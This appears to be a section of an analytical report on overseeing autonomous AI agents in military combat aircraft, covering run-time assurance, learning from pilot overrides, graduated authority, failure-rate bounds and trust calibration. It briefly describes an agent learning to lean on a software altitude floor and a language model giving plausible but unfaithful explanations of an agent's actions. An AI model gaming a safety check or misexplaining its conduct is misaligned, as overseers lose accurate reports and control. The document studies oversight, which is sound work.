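*Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that testing on the X-62A, a single aircraft, takes too much money and time for a plan to field more than a thousand CCA. The paper also criticized the jet's lack of real sensors, which the Air Force has since begun to fix. In April 2026, an agent used live infrared data to guide the X-62A through 27 intercepts of a real T-38 trainer over eight flights, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force expands autonomous flight tests with live, AI-enabled intercepts* (2026). Real sensors matter for correction because an agent that reacts badly to a lost or late track will never show this fault if the simulated track is always perfect.

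To get more aircraft, the Air Force and DARPA are converting ordinary F-16s under a programme called VENOM, the Viper Experimentation and Next-generation Operations Model. In 2024, The War Zone put the number at six. The first flights, in June 2026, checked that the modified jets worked safely. In July an agent controlled one in the air, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *VENOM program progresses to piloted flights, autonomy tests* (2026). Pilots stay in the cockpit to monitor the agents.

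A VENOM pilot can start or stop the autonomy by flipping a switch. DARPA (2026) says the conversion kit automates the jet's flight controls and sensors without changing its core software, so a pilot who switches the agent off should be back in a normal F-16. This makes the immediate correction simple, but a lasting one may get harder with several jets in the air, because a fault found on one has to be fixed on all of them. The test pilots who develop the system and those who judge its military use work at the same base, which should help. An officer said this allows them to collaborate daily, in Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's *Autonomous F-16 program advances with modifications, simulations*.

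VENOM's next task is to test multiple agents for DARPA's Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements programme, which focuses on combat beyond visual range. The first flights were meant to test the equipment, and the July announcements show that it works. They don't include the number of flights an agent controlled or the number of times a pilot switched an agent off.

### A minimum altitude enforced by software

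Run-time assurance corrects the agent faster than a pilot can. The simplest version does not intervene until a crash is imminent, then takes full control and flies a preset escape maneuver. F-16s already have such a system for human pilots, which rolls the wings level and pulls up if it predicts that the jet will hit the ground.

Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a gentler method on the X-62A. Their program keeps asking how close the aircraft would come to a limit if it began its escape manoeuvre now, in this case a level turn through 180 degrees. Call the smallest margin on that predicted path h. The program then mixes the operator's command with the escape command:

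command = (1 − λ) × operator's command + λ × escape command, where λ = exp(−β × h).

When h is large, λ is almost 0 and the operator flies normally. When h falls to 0, λ is 1 and the program has full control. The designers choose β, which sets how early the program steps in. If β is 0.002 per foot, a value chosen here for illustration, λ is 0.14 at a margin of 1,000 feet and 0.5 at about 350 feet.

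In one test, the team told the pilot to try to fly through a floor of 18,700 feet and a ceiling of 22,700 feet, but the jet stayed between them. λ was always below 1, so the pilot kept some control throughout, and λ fell quickly when the pilot turned away from a limit. Across five flights in September 2024, the program completed all 14 test scenarios, which also included a border that the jet must not cross. The jet violated only the g-force limit, which it sometimes exceeded by a fraction of a g because its controls responded in a more complicated way than the program's simplified model.

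The program began to intervene well above the floor, which took away airspace that the pilot could have used safely. When the pilot kept pushing down, the jet bobbed up and down as control passed back and forth. Singletary and colleagues could have reduced the bobbing by giving the program more control near the limit, but they chose to leave more with the pilot. The opposite choice might be reasonable for an uncrewed CCA, since it has no pilot aboard who would mind the program taking over.

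In these flights, a human operator tried to break the rules. That is a hard test, but it doesn't fully represent an agent, which can issue commands much faster than a pilot and combine them in ways no pilot would think of. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) applied a related method to a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, but only in a simulation of the X-62A. In flight tests in April 2026, testers put another company's agent on the jet and checked updated safety rules meant to keep it within limits set by the operator, as Kohler describes in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*. The Air Force intends to run different vendors' agents on the same aircraft, so the limits have to hold whichever agent is flying.

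Run-time assurance works best for limits that a computer can measure and predict. A minimum altitude, or floor, keeps an aircraft from hitting the ground but doesn't stop it from attacking the wrong target from a safe height. Run-time assurance also doesn't change the agent's policy. An agent that dives at the floor 30 times in a sortie and gets pushed back each time will land with no altitude violations on record. Engineers therefore need to log every push as they would a pilot's correction. They also need to be careful when they retrain the agent with the floor switched on. If training doesn't penalize dives at the floor, the agent may learn to rely on the floor to stop its descent.

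Test teams still keep a human as a backup to the software. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022), a safety analysis for a planned test of an AI wingman, made the safety pilot the last line of defence. The team planned to simulate every scenario before flying it, and to keep the aircraft far enough apart for a pilot to recover if the software let one cross a boundary.

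### Overrides as training data

An override can prompt an engineer to look for a fault. If recorded properly, it also shows a situation the agent reached through its own decisions and how a skilled pilot responded. Ordinary recordings for imitation learning contain few such examples.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, worked out how much it can help. Suppose a policy trained by plain imitation picks a wrong action in a fraction ε of the situations that the expert visited, a task lasts T steps, and each step costs between 0 and 1, where 1 is as bad as possible. The policy has T chances to make its first mistake. In the worst case, that mistake takes it somewhere it has never seen, and every remaining step goes wrong, up to T of them. Its total cost can therefore exceed the expert's by as much as

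T × ε × T = εT².

Their method is DAgger, in which the expert corrects the learner's choices in situations it reached by itself. Each round adds the corrections to all the earlier data and retrains the policy. Under the paper's assumptions, the extra cost of the best resulting policy is at most

uεT + a constant.

Here u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. It is small if the expert can recover quickly from any mistake. For ε = 0.001 and T = 100, and leaving out u and the constant, the bound is 10 for plain imitation and 0.1 for DAgger. An agent trained by plain imitation might therefore do as badly as if 10 of the 100 steps had gone completely wrong, compared with a tenth of one step for DAgger.

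That hundredfold gap overstates what an air force should expect. Both numbers are upper bounds, and plain imitation often does better than its bound. The comparison leaves out a constant that may be much larger than 0.1. The two values of ε also measure different things, since DAgger's covers the awkward situations the learner gets into, where mistakes are more likely. DAgger's guarantee requires many rounds, roughly in proportion to u times T. That is practical in a simulator, but the X-62A's 21 flights would be very few.

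The assumption about recovery is the most worrying one in air combat. Any pilot can correct a 200-foot drift out of formation in seconds, but turning tail to a missile at the wrong moment may be impossible to recover from. In the worst case u equals T, and with u = 100 DAgger's bound is 10 again, before adding the constant. The theoretical case for learning from corrections is therefore much stronger for formation flying and searches than for the last seconds of a fight.

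DAgger is also awkward for pilots because, in its simple form, the expert names the right action while the policy keeps flying. A pilot would have to say how far to move the stick without moving it or feeling the aircraft respond. A later version, HG-DAgger, lets the human take full control at any time, much as a safety pilot already does, and learns from the human's actions. *UniIntervene++* (2026), which surveys these methods, explains that a robot-learning system called Sirius goes further by treating takeovers as evidence of how much the human trusts the robot.

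A flight lead's overrides are harder to learn from than a safety pilot's. The safety pilot takes the stick and shows the agent how to fly out of trouble, but the lead sends a new directive, such as "return to formation", which shows only that the lead no longer wanted the old task done. If the agent was searching an area, it may have been searching badly, or the lead may have ended a good search because the tanker aircraft had arrived early. Without a recorded reason, a training program would count both cases as mistakes by the agent.

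### Late, inconsistent and overcautious overrides

Pilots take over some time after the agent goes wrong, and the delay affects what the agent learns. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (Zhu, Meger and Dudek, 2026) gives the example of a robot that drifts off its path towards a tree. If the expert takes over just before the crash, the robot learns to avoid trees but not to stay on the path.

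The same thing would happen with the agent that closed too fast for a gunshot. At a closing speed of 300 knots, two jets get about 500 feet closer every second. A pilot who waits three seconds to see whether the agent will slow down takes control more than 1,500 feet closer to the other jet than one who acts at once, and the recording then shows a hard turn away at short range. An agent that copies this turn learns to break off violently, when the pilot wanted it to approach more slowly.

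Zhu and colleagues found that late interventions taught a policy less than prompt ones. Some of their human experts intervened late without being asked to, either because they didn't react in time or because they waited to see whether the agent would recover from a mistake. The researchers expect delays to grow as people come to trust a policy, so each override would teach the agent less as it improved. They built this growth into their experiments by raising the experts' target tolerance over time, so it remains an assumption about people.

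Their remedy is to ask experts afterwards roughly how much error they were tolerating. Suppose one pilot tolerated a lot and still took over, while another tolerated no more than that and let the agent continue. The agent almost certainly flew worse for the first pilot. From many such pairs, a program learns to score how bad each action is, including the early ones that nobody corrected. The policy then trains to avoid actions with bad scores as well as to copy the expert. In simulated driving and with a simulated humanoid robot, this reduced crashes without making the policy worse at its task. The method relies on people judging honestly how late they were to intervene, and a pilot may not want to admit to having been distracted in a debrief with a supervisor listening.

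Inconsistent overrides can also teach the agent a manoeuvre that no pilot flew. If one pilot always avoids a collision by breaking left and another by breaking right, a policy trained to minimise its average squared error will average the two turns and fly straight ahead into the collision. Engineers can use a model that represents the two turns as separate options, or agree with the squadron on one standard response before they collect any data. Agreeing on a standard response is easier and suits military flying, which already has them for most emergencies.

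An overcautious pilot makes the agent overcautious too, because each early takeover is recorded as a "mistake" by the agent. The agent's action might have turned out fine, but the takeover prevents anyone from finding out. Engineers can partly find out in a simulator. They start the simulation from the moment of the takeover, let the agent continue a few hundred times with small variations in wind and in the opponent's moves, and count how often it gets into trouble. If it stays safe in nearly all of the runs, the takeover reflects the pilot's caution rather than an error by the agent, and engineers shouldn't train the agent to avoid that situation.

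The absence of an override is the weakest data, because it may mean either that the agent was flying well or that the pilot was looking at the radar. A program that treats a missing override as approval will learn most of its bad behavior in the busiest parts of a mission, when pilots are least able to intervene.

### Should agents learn in service?

The discussion so far assumes that an agent changes only on the ground. In principle, it could also keep learning in flight, and some robots already learn while operating. The system in *UniIntervene++* trains a policy on a physical robot together with a second agent that learns when to step in and correct the policy. A human takes over only as a last safeguard.

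Supporters argue that combat changes faster than any release schedule, and that an enemy who finds a weakness in the agents will use it the next day. Researchers use the term concept drift for the general problem, in which the world gradually stops resembling the data an agent learned from. DARPA plans to study it in the programme that the VENOM jets will support. Another promised benefit is shared experience. Brandon Tseng, a co-founder of Shield AI, told The War Zone that with "fleet learning" the aircraft would always get better and every one of them would always carry the best available AI pilot.

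Aircraft can share experience without learning in flight. Engineers can train one new version of the agent on recordings of every aircraft's sorties, test it, and then install it on all of them. If each aircraft learned alone, it would gain only its own experience, and after a month a squadron of 12 would have 12 different agents for the flight lead to keep track of.

The strongest objection to learning in flight is that it makes earlier tests out of date. A team may have spent months testing a policy, but the first change in the air turns it into one that nobody has tested. Certification was already difficult even without in-flight learning. In 2024 James Valpiani, then commander of the Test Pilot School, said that no civil or military pathway existed to certify machine-learning agents for flight-critical systems. Run-time assurance could keep a changing policy above a minimum altitude,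 but couldn't prevent it from getting worse at telling a decoy from a fighter.

Agents also learn poorly by trial and error on real flights. A simulator shows at once whether the missile hit and how close the enemy was to firing. In service, an agent that flew past a hidden launcher may never find out, and then it gets no signal to improve. Peacetime sorties contain few surprises, and in war the enemy chooses many of the surprises. An enemy that knows the drones learn can fly harmlessly along the same route every day for a month, until the agents learn to ignore aircraft there, and then attack along it.

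A slow release process is also dangerous, which people who oppose learning in flight sometimes overlook. If an enemy changes its jamming and the fix takes six weeks to arrive, crews may die in the meantime. Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* (2026) presents Have Remy as an accelerated development cycle, and the company says its engineers developed and tested updates in hours. This suggests that training need not cause the delay. Most of the six weeks would probably be spent finding the cause, testing the fix and approving it. An air force can shorten these steps by preparing test sets in advance and keeping decision-makers on call.

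Some learning in flight is reasonable when its range is narrow. An agent could adjust its estimate of the wind, or learn that its flight lead prefers a wingman 2 km away instead of 3, as long as engineers have tested every value it could reach. A new policy can also run on the aircraft without controlling it, recording what it would have done while the approved policy flies. This gives engineers evidence from real missions before anybody relies on the new policy, although the recording can't show what would have happened if the new policy had been flying.

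For the rest of its behaviour, a CCA should fly with a fixed policy and record data for training after it lands. The fleet would still learn, but people would supervise the training and could reject bad lessons. This supervision matters more for agents than for human pilots, because a bad update could reach every CCA in service, while a pilot's bad habit mostly stays with that pilot. Squadrons should therefore install a new version on a few aircraft at a time and keep the old one ready to reload.

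## Giving the agent more authority in steps

When an air force releases a new version of an agent, it has to decide what the agent may do without asking. The usual plan, known as graduated trust, is to allow a few simple tasks first and add harder ones as evidence builds up. The name is a little misleading, because "trust" here means a decision by the organisation rather than a pilot's feeling about the machine. A responsible officer signs the decision, and it binds all pilots, however confident they are in the agent.

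### A permission for each task

The decision must specify the task, the evidence required and the events that would cancel the permission if it is to be useful to a squadron. Here is an invented example of a squadron's list.

| Task the agent may do without asking | Evidence required first | What suspends the permission |
|---|---|---|
| Hold position beside a crewed fighter | 300 flights without breaking the minimum distance, some of them in cloud | One breach of the minimum distance, or a retrained policy |
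| Continue a search after losing the link | Simulated link failures, then 50 flights on which testers cut the link on purpose | A failure to reach the meeting point |
| Change route to avoid a radar | Flights against several types of radar | Intelligence that the enemy has changed its radars |
| Release a weapon | No record is enough, because a human decides | Does not apply |

Without the last column, officers would have to decide whether to withdraw a permission just after an accident, when they are under the most pressure. Because each permission has its own row, an agent that loses its permission to search alone can still hold formation.

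Maj. Gen. Luke Cropsey, who ran the US Air Force's command-and-control programmes, gave a good reason for starting with narrow tasks in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*. Experienced officers have a fair idea of what the answer to a narrow task should look like, so they can check the AI's work. The article also describes an experiment in which an AI produced a plan of attack in 10 seconds, compared with 16 minutes for a person. Some of the AI's plans were unworkable. One proposed infrared-guided weapons in cloudy weather, which any weapons officer would notice. A flaw in the timing of a 40-aircraft raid is much harder to notice, so as the agent gets more authority, officers are less able to catch its mistakes by intuition and have to rely on test records instead.

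Somebody also has to accept the risk that remains. Col. Alec Spencer's office decides which weapons an aircraft can safely carry. In Aerospace America's *Air Force Pushes Collaborative Combat Aircraft from Concept to Combat Readiness* (2026), he said that if a combat unit has an urgent need, engineers may offer an 80% solution instead of a 99.9% one, provided they clearly describe the remaining risk, which he then accepts on behalf of the Air Force. The percentages are figures of speech, not failure rates, but the procedure would suit agents too.

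### How a wingman becomes a flight lead

Fighter squadrons already give human pilots more authority in steps. A new US fighter pilot first qualifies as a wingman. Once the pilot has flown enough, the squadron commander can nominate the pilot for a flight lead upgrade, a course in which the candidate plans, briefs, leads and debriefs practice missions while an instructor grades each one. The candidate repeats any mission that goes badly. The commander then certifies the pilot to lead a pair and, after further training, a formation of four. A pilot can lose the qualification by making a serious mistake or flying too little.

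The Air Force has borrowed from this system. At an Air & Space Forces Association panel in February, transcribed as *Integrating CCAs into the Operational Force* (2026), Lt. Col. Matthew Jensen compared the agent to a student pilot. Jensen commanded the Experimental Operations Unit, which works out how to use CCA. The agent first has to show that it can fly, stay inside its airspace and avoid other aircraft. The unit then adds harder tasks. The eventual goal is an agent as good as a highly proficient fighter pilot.

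Written standards, graded flights and the commander's right to withdraw a qualification all transfer well to agents, but the instructor's judgement transfers less well. After watching a human candidate lead three missions, an instructor can ask what the candidate would have done if the tanker had been late, and can form a view of how they would handle a mission they haven't flown. With an agent, three missions are evidence only about those missions and others very like them.

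Questioning the agent might narrow this gap. Jensen described debriefs in which software engineers searched the code for the reason behind a manoeuvre, and said that this would never work in a squadron. Jensen would like a large language model to explain what the agent did and why. However, a language model can produce a plausible explanation that has little to do with the actual cause. The squadron would also need to test the explanations, for example by removing the supposed cause in a simulator and checking whether the agent behaves differently.

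Another difference is that an agent can be copied, so it can build a record faster than a human wingman. If thirty aircraft running the same version each fly ten good missions, they can pool them into a record of 300. But if one of them shows a serious fault, the squadron may have to suspend all 30, which it would not do with human wingmen.

The agent also needs no practice to stay proficient, as Jensen pointed out. But the enemy changes, so each permission should expire after a fixed period even if nothing has gone wrong.

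The comparison fails most plainly because a wingman who passes the upgrade takes command of others, while current plans leave command with the human. A CCA also may not have a regular lead. Brig. Gen. David Epperson, who commanded the Air Force Warfare Center, told the AFA panel that the aircraft might pass back and forth between several crewed fighters, and warned against assuming that they would fly like an ordinary member of a formation. A qualification that depends on one lead knowing one wingman's habits would not suit that arrangement.

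### The ladder of tests

Publicly disclosed US testing has progressed from simulation to hardware tests, then to solo flights, flights beside crewed fighters, flights directed from a cockpit and finally larger exercises.

Simulation comes first because mistakes there do little harm. Col. Timothy Helfrich, who oversaw the purchase of fighters and CCA, told the same panel that pilots trying the controls at first wanted every piece of information and control over every small action. After watching the agent do a task hundreds of times in the virtual environment, they asked to see less and began giving it short plays. This is useful for designing displays, because a screen that suits a beginner will probably annoy an experienced user. It is weaker evidence that the pilots were right to give up that control, since all those runs took place in the same simulated world.

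Next, in software-in-the-loop testing, engineers run the real software against a simulated aircraft. In hardware-in-the-loop testing, they run it on the real onboard computer, so delays and faulty connections show up before takeoff. According to D'Urso, Anduril had done both, along with tests on the aircraft itself, before a fighter pilot directed its CCA in the air.

Anduril's YFQ-44A began flying in October 2025, and the company emphasised that it flew semi-autonomously from its first flight (Losey, 2025, *Anduril's drone wingman begins flight tests*). On the February 2026 flight, according to Aerospace America, Shield AI's agent flew a set of test cards, which are written instructions for each manoeuvre, and Anduril's agent then flew the same cards. The comparison was fair because both agents flew the same tasks on the same aircraft, but one sortie is far too few to rank them.

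In summer 2026, CCA flew beside crewed fighters that did not control them. Such flights test whether people who will never give the agent an order trust it. Jensen gave the example of a strike force of 150 aircraft in which the uncrewed ones have their own block of airspace. Every crew nearby has to believe that they will stay in it and not enter someone else's on the way home.

Defense One's *The pilot of an F-22 just controlled a drone wingman in flight* (2025) reported that the pilot directed an MQ-20, used as a stand-in, from the cockpit. In October 2026, a pilot directed the YFQ-44A the same way. Later that month, several CCA flew together using tactics for combat beyond visual range, according to Stassis. This month's exercise in Florida is the first of the larger exercises, and Jensen also wants to take CCA to Red Flag, the Air Force's best-known large combat exercise.

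These steps did not happen in strict order. The F-22 pilot directed the stand-in about ten days before the first reports of the YFQ-44A flying. The YFQ-44A fired a missile in July 2026, about three months before any fighter pilot directed the aircraft. The aircraft, weapons, agent and cockpit controls have progressed on separate schedules, so a milestone for one is poor evidence that the whole combination is ready.

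The X-62A follows a separate path because its safety pilot makes it possible to try an agent in close combat early. But the results don't fully transfer to an aircraft without a safety pilot.

A team at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida followed a smaller series of steps with the XQ-58. According to Aerospace America, the team began with navigation and safety checks and moved on to one-against-one intercepts beyond visual range. It then flew a two-against-two fight in which an F-15E and an F-16 worked with the drones. The agents ranged from simple scripts to policies trained by deep reinforcement learning. The team used the last event mainly to study the pilots' workload and awareness, and it led to recommendations on how a cockpit should display what an agent intends to do.

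The Eglin agents, including the most advanced ones, always had to ask permission before taking a simulated shot. Their tasks became harder, but their authority over weapons stayed the same. People tend to confuse gains in ability with gains in authority. The tests show what an agent can do, and the Air Force could complete every step without letting an agent make any new decision alone. The Air Force has not published the pass marks for moving from one step to the next, so outsiders can't tell whether it moved on because of good results or because the next step was scheduled.

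### What a run of clean flights shows

Suppose an agent has flown 30 times without a failure. If it fails on a fraction p of flights, and each flight is independent of the others, the chance of n clean flights in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set that chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small p, the natural logarithm of 1 − p is roughly −p, and the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So

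p ≈ 3/n.

After 30 flights without a failure, the 95% upper bound on an agent's failure rate is about 10%. An agent that fails on one flight in ten still has a 4% chance of getting through 30 flights without a failure. After 300 flights without a failure, the upper bound is about 1%. The true rate may be much lower, but the flights alone can't show that.

Rare failures take a long time to rule out. Supporting a claim that the agent fails at most once in 10,000 flights would take 30,000 flights without a failure. A fleet of 150 CCA, each flying twice a week, would need almost two years to fly that many, and the agent would have to stay the same throughout.

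One failure raises the bound, but the earlier flights still count. With one failure in n flights, the bound is about 4.7/n, so one failure in 300 flights gives 1.6%. To get back to 1%, the squadron would need about 470 flights in total with no second failure. Whether it should wait that long depends on what failed, because the formula counts a late turn and a near-collision equally.

The definition of a failure matters too. A team that counts only crashes could report 30 flights without a failure even if safety pilots had taken over on 12 of them. Since nobody knows how those 12 would have ended, a cautious team counts every takeover as a failure unless there is good evidence that the agent would have recovered.

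Independent trials are hard to achieve. The X-62A's 27 intercepts in April came from only eight flights. If all 27 succeeded and were independent, the upper bound on the failure rate would be about 11%. But intercepts on the same flight share the weather, the sensor and the target's pilot. If they are so alike that each flight amounts to one trial, the bound rises to about 31% (from the exact formula, because 3/n is too rough for so few trials). The right figure is probably between the two.

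Retraining may reset the count of clean flights to zero, because the old policy flew them. Kendall, the former Air Force secretary, recalled a flight in an AI-modified F-16 after which testers could run a million simulations, adjust the software overnight and fly again the next day, according to Defense News' *Trust between operators, CCAs starts with simulations, former Air Force secretary* (2026). Jensen hopes for the same with CCA, with pilots reporting a problem at the debrief and flying a corrected version the next morning, but conceded that this "might be a little ways off". Overnight retraining would be excellent for fixing faults, but it would make a long record of clean flights very hard to build. A squadron that flew ten sorties a day and retrained the agent every night would never have more than ten clean flights on the current policy, which is compatible with a failure rate of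 26%.

The count doesn't always have to restart. If engineers change one branch of a behaviour tree and leave the others alone, earlier flights still count for the other branches. A retrained neural network is harder to deal with, because the same set of numbers produces all its behaviour and retraining may have changed any of it. Engineers can feed recordings of old flights to the new policy and compare its commands with the old ones. If they agree closely, that is a reason to count some of the earlier flights, though the recordings contain only situations that arose under the old policy. Earlier flights should mostly still count for an unchanged run-time assurance program, because it is meant to enforce the limits whatever the agent commands.

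A squadron could also keep two versions of the agent. One stays frozen and builds up a record in service while the other changes every night at a test base. The frozen version will be somewhat out of date, but its pilots will know that its whole record comes from the version they fly with.

A million overnight simulations without a failure would support a failure rate below three in a million, but only in the simulator. If the simulator misrepresents one real situation in 100, the agent could still fail on 1% of real flights.

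The bound applies only to flights like those in the sample, where testers choose the situations. Because the enemy chooses many of the situations in combat, more testing can't fully establish how often an agent will fail there. Suppose an agent fails only when two opponents approach from particular angles while jamming on a particular frequency, and this happens on 1% of test flights. An enemy who discovers this can create the same conditions every time, raising the agent's failure rate against that enemy from 1% to nearly 100%, even though the agent hasn't changed.

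The aircraft may also fail together. If four aircraft each had an independent 1% chance of failing, all four would fail at once about one time in 100 million. But if all four run copies of the same policy, the same trick can make them all fail. Heather Penney of the Mitchell Institute, an air power think tank, moderated the AFA panel and mentioned war reserve modes as one source of such surprises. These are radar and jamming settings that a country keeps secret until a war, so testers can only guess at them. An air force might therefore want to give its agents less authority in the first days of a war than their peacetime record would justify, although commanders would probably ask for more.

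### Simulation, doctrine and permissions

At a Mitchell Institute roundtable in July 2026, Kendall argued that trust needs a basis that builds up over time, and that the best tool for building it is simulation with human pilots in the loop, because it allows many more trials than flying. Pilots sit in simulated cockpits, see the same threats and friendly aircraft, and fight the battle together. Kendall said that in these battles the side with CCA was thrashing the side without them and "not losing any manned fighters".

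This striking result shows what CCA could contribute if they behaved as the simulation assumes, but it isn't evidence that they will. Helfrich had some evidence from early flights, in which the agents behaved as they had in the virtual environment, though the team was still learning how to account for wind. A few such flights are encouraging, but the hard cases will come when many aircraft share the airspace and opponents are trying to cause confusion.

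Kendall looked forward to seeing CCA at Red Flag but worried that the service would use early setbacks as an excuse to "retreat". His worry is reasonable, since one embarrassing failure in front of hundreds of aircrew could outweigh a long clean record in people's minds. A written rule for withdrawing permissions would help, because the service could respond to a failure without arguing about the programme's future. For example, an agent that strayed out of its airspace would lose permission to fly near other formations until engineers had found the cause.

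Enthusiasm can also do harm. Kendall was reassured by operators' support and quoted a young fighter pilot who said the aircraft "are going to save our lives". People who believe that will be reluctant to suspend one of the agent's permissions shortly before a war, even when the evidence justifies it.

By September the discussion had moved beyond simulators. According to *Will airmen trust AI?* (Tucker, 2026), leaders and operators will need new doctrine, training and permissions to become comfortable with AI agents. Doctrine, a military's official account of how it fights, would have to cover who may direct a CCA that several fighters share and what the other aircraft do if it drops out. In February, Jensen's unit had some concepts and many "whiteboard ideas". Epperson said "We're not there yet" about preparing aircrew to adapt as the software changes.

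Permissions are the part least developed in public. Michael Hiatt, chief technology officer of Epirus, which makes counter-drone weapons, described a possible direction at an Air Force conference that month. Barrett (2026) reports in *‘It’s not science fiction’* that Hiatt expects humans to begin "in the loop" and eventually to start the process and then stand outside it. Hiatt was talking about defending against drone attacks that leave people only seconds to react. A system built for that has one narrow job, often around a fixed site. A CCA may share the sky with friendly fighters and airliners, so success against small drones would not justify giving it the same freedom.

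### A model of authority and trust

Some researchers want authority to rise and fall continuously. Maathuis and Cools (2025), in *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations*, simulated a human and an AI learning from each other. The simulation tracks six quantities over time: the human's expertise, the AI's competence, their shared awareness of the situation, the human's trust, the AI's authority and the human's workload. Each affects some of the others, so a small change in one can grow or fade as its effects spread.

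Authority changes at the rate

0.45T + 0.35S − 0.25σ,

where T is trust, S is shared awareness and σ (sigma) is uncertainty about the environment. Trust and shared awareness push authority up and uncertainty pulls it down. In the paper's example, T starts at 0.40, S at 0.25 and σ at 0.35. The rate is then 0.18 + 0.0875 − 0.0875 = 0.18, so authority, which starts at 0.20, begins to rise.

Maathuis and Cools intend authority to fall whenever uncertainty spikes, but with these numbers it wouldn't. At the starting values of T and S, authority would shrink only if uncertainty exceeded 0.2675 ÷ 0.25, or 1.07, which is impossible if uncertainty runs from 0 to 1, as the example suggests. Trust or shared awareness would have to fall first. If uncertainty doubled to 0.70, for example, authority would start to shrink only once trust had dropped from 0.40 to below about 0.19.

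This delays reductions in the AI's authority, and the simulation illustrates the risk. The human and the AI spend an hour planning a strike on an air-defence network in a coastal city. They have to weigh the military advantage against the harm to civilians, since the attack could cut hospital data links. For the first 30 minutes both learn, trust and authority rise, and the balance stays slightly favourable. Trust then collapses too fast for the oversight process to reduce the AI's authority gradually, and the authority drops abruptly. The military advantage turns negative while the expected harm to civilians stays high.

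The collapse illustrates how a slow brake can turn a gradual withdrawal into a sudden one, but it can't show how likely this is in a real team, let alone in a cockpit. The model represents a planning cell, and its coefficients are assumed values that nobody has measured in pilots. Tripling the last coefficient to 0.75 would lower the uncertainty threshold from 1.07 to about 0.36, and the agent would start with almost no growth in authority. The loss of military advantage also follows partly from the model's assumption that advantage depends on how much authority the AI has. Another equation looks doubtful as printed, because it makes workload grow faster when the AI has more authority, although the paper describes the term as the relief that autonomy brings.

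### Changing authority during a mission

An agent's authority has to mean particular decisions, such as whether it may change its route or leave its patrol area without asking, because a flight lead can't do much with a number like 0.38. A few named settings would be easier to remember than a sliding scale. The squadron could set a maximum before takeoff, and the lead could then lower the setting in flight or raise it again up to that maximum. That limit would stop a tired or frightened pilot from giving the agent a task that nobody has tested.

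Software could also change the setting automatically, since the pilot may be too busy to do it. In the model by Maathuis and Cools, the agent's authority and the rate of new tasks both fall when the human's workload passes a safe threshold. That is sensible in a planning cell, where a commander can postpone the next decision, but a flight lead can't delay an enemy attack. If the agent starts asking for approval while the lead is evading a missile, the requests add to the lead's workload. An overloaded pilot may need the agent to keep its authority, or even gain some, for simple tasks on which it has a good record.

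An automatic rule can also switch the agent's authority back and forth. If the agent has to ask permission whenever its uncertainty passes 0.60, and the value wavers between 0.59 and 0.61, its authority will change every few seconds. Engineers usually prevent this with two thresholds. The agent might have to start asking permission at 0.60 and be allowed to act without asking again only below 0.40.

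The greater danger is a change that the pilot doesn't notice. In July 2013, the crew of Asiana Airlines Flight 214, a Boeing 777, approached San Francisco believing that the automatic throttle was controlling their speed. One of the pilot's actions had switched it to a mode that left speed control to the crew. The aircraft slowed until it was too late to recover. It hit a seawall short of the runway, and three passengers died.

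A lead could overestimate or underestimate a CCA's authority. A lead who thinks the agent still needs approval may be surprised when it leaves its patrol area to follow a target. A lead who thinks it can act alone may turn away while it circles, waiting for approval of an on-screen request that nobody has seen. The second mistake leaves the aircraft predictable, low on fuel and not guarding anything, even though it looks safer than the first.

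Handing over control makes such mistakes more likely. Jensen expects that dozens of people may interact with one CCA in a day. Some of them may be on the ground, since the U.S. Air Force tried out portable CCA command stations from five vendors in August 2026. A flight lead could easily take over an aircraft whose authority someone else changed an hour earlier. The handover should include the current authority settings, and the new lead should read them back before taking control.

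Reductions in the agent's authority should usually take effect at once, with both a sound and a message, while increases should wait until the pilot has acknowledged them. A squadron can test this easily by changing the agent's authority during a simulator session, telling the pilot only through the normal display, and timing how long the pilot takes to notice.

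## Checking whether the pilot's trust matches the agent's reliability

An air force can give an agent permission to change its own route, but each pilot still decides how closely to watch it. A pilot who trusts the agent too little ends up doing its work as well as their own, and one who trusts it too much will miss its mistakes. To tell whether either is happening, evaluators have to measure both the pilot's trust and the agent's reliability. Most researchers have concentrated on the pilot, and few have checked whether the pilot's trust was justified.

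### Calibrated trust

The usual definition of trust comes from John Lee and Katrina See's *Trust in Automation* (2004). It is the attitude that an agent will help people reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and they have something to lose. Trust is calibrated when it matches what the agent can do. Lee and See also wanted trust to change noticeably when the agent's ability changes, and to be specific to a function and a time. A pilot who rates an agent "8 out of 10" for everything may be right on average but badly wrong about how well it holds formation in cloud.

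Taylor (2022), in *Toward Calibrating Trust in Autonomy*, presents a test, devised by Kazuo Okamura and Seiji Yamada, that takes the pilot's own ability into account. P_auto is the chance that the agent succeeds at a task, P_man is the chance that the pilot succeeds without it, and P_trust is the pilot's estimate of P_auto. Then

over-trust: P_trust > P_man > P_auto

under-trust: P_trust < P_man < P_auto.

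Suppose the agent succeeds in 90% of intercepts and the pilot in 80%. A pilot who puts the agent's rate at 70% under-trusts it and will take over a job that the agent does better. A pilot who puts it at 85% also underestimates the agent, but this does no harm because the pilot still leaves the job to it. The test is harder to apply to a CCA because the flight lead can't take over its controls. P_man then has to be the chance that the lead's replacement order works, and nobody has published that figure.

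Even a good measurement of trust may not predict reliance. A busy pilot may rely on an agent they distrust, and a pilot who trusts one may still fly by hand to stay in practice. *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025) found a gap between trust and reliance among 17 active-duty US Army aviators. In four five-minute computer trials, the aviators simultaneously tracked a target, managed resources, monitored systems and handled communications. They could hand any of these tasks to automation, which was set to 70% reliability in some trials and 90% in others.

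Neither the aviators' general readiness to trust technology nor the trust they reported after each trial predicted how much they used the automation. They also used it about as much when it was 70% reliable as when it was 90% reliable. The kind of task mattered much more. They chose to hand over resource management in 59 of 68 trials and tracking in 51, but communications in only 25. When the automation prompted them to use it, they were more likely to agree if their workload was high.

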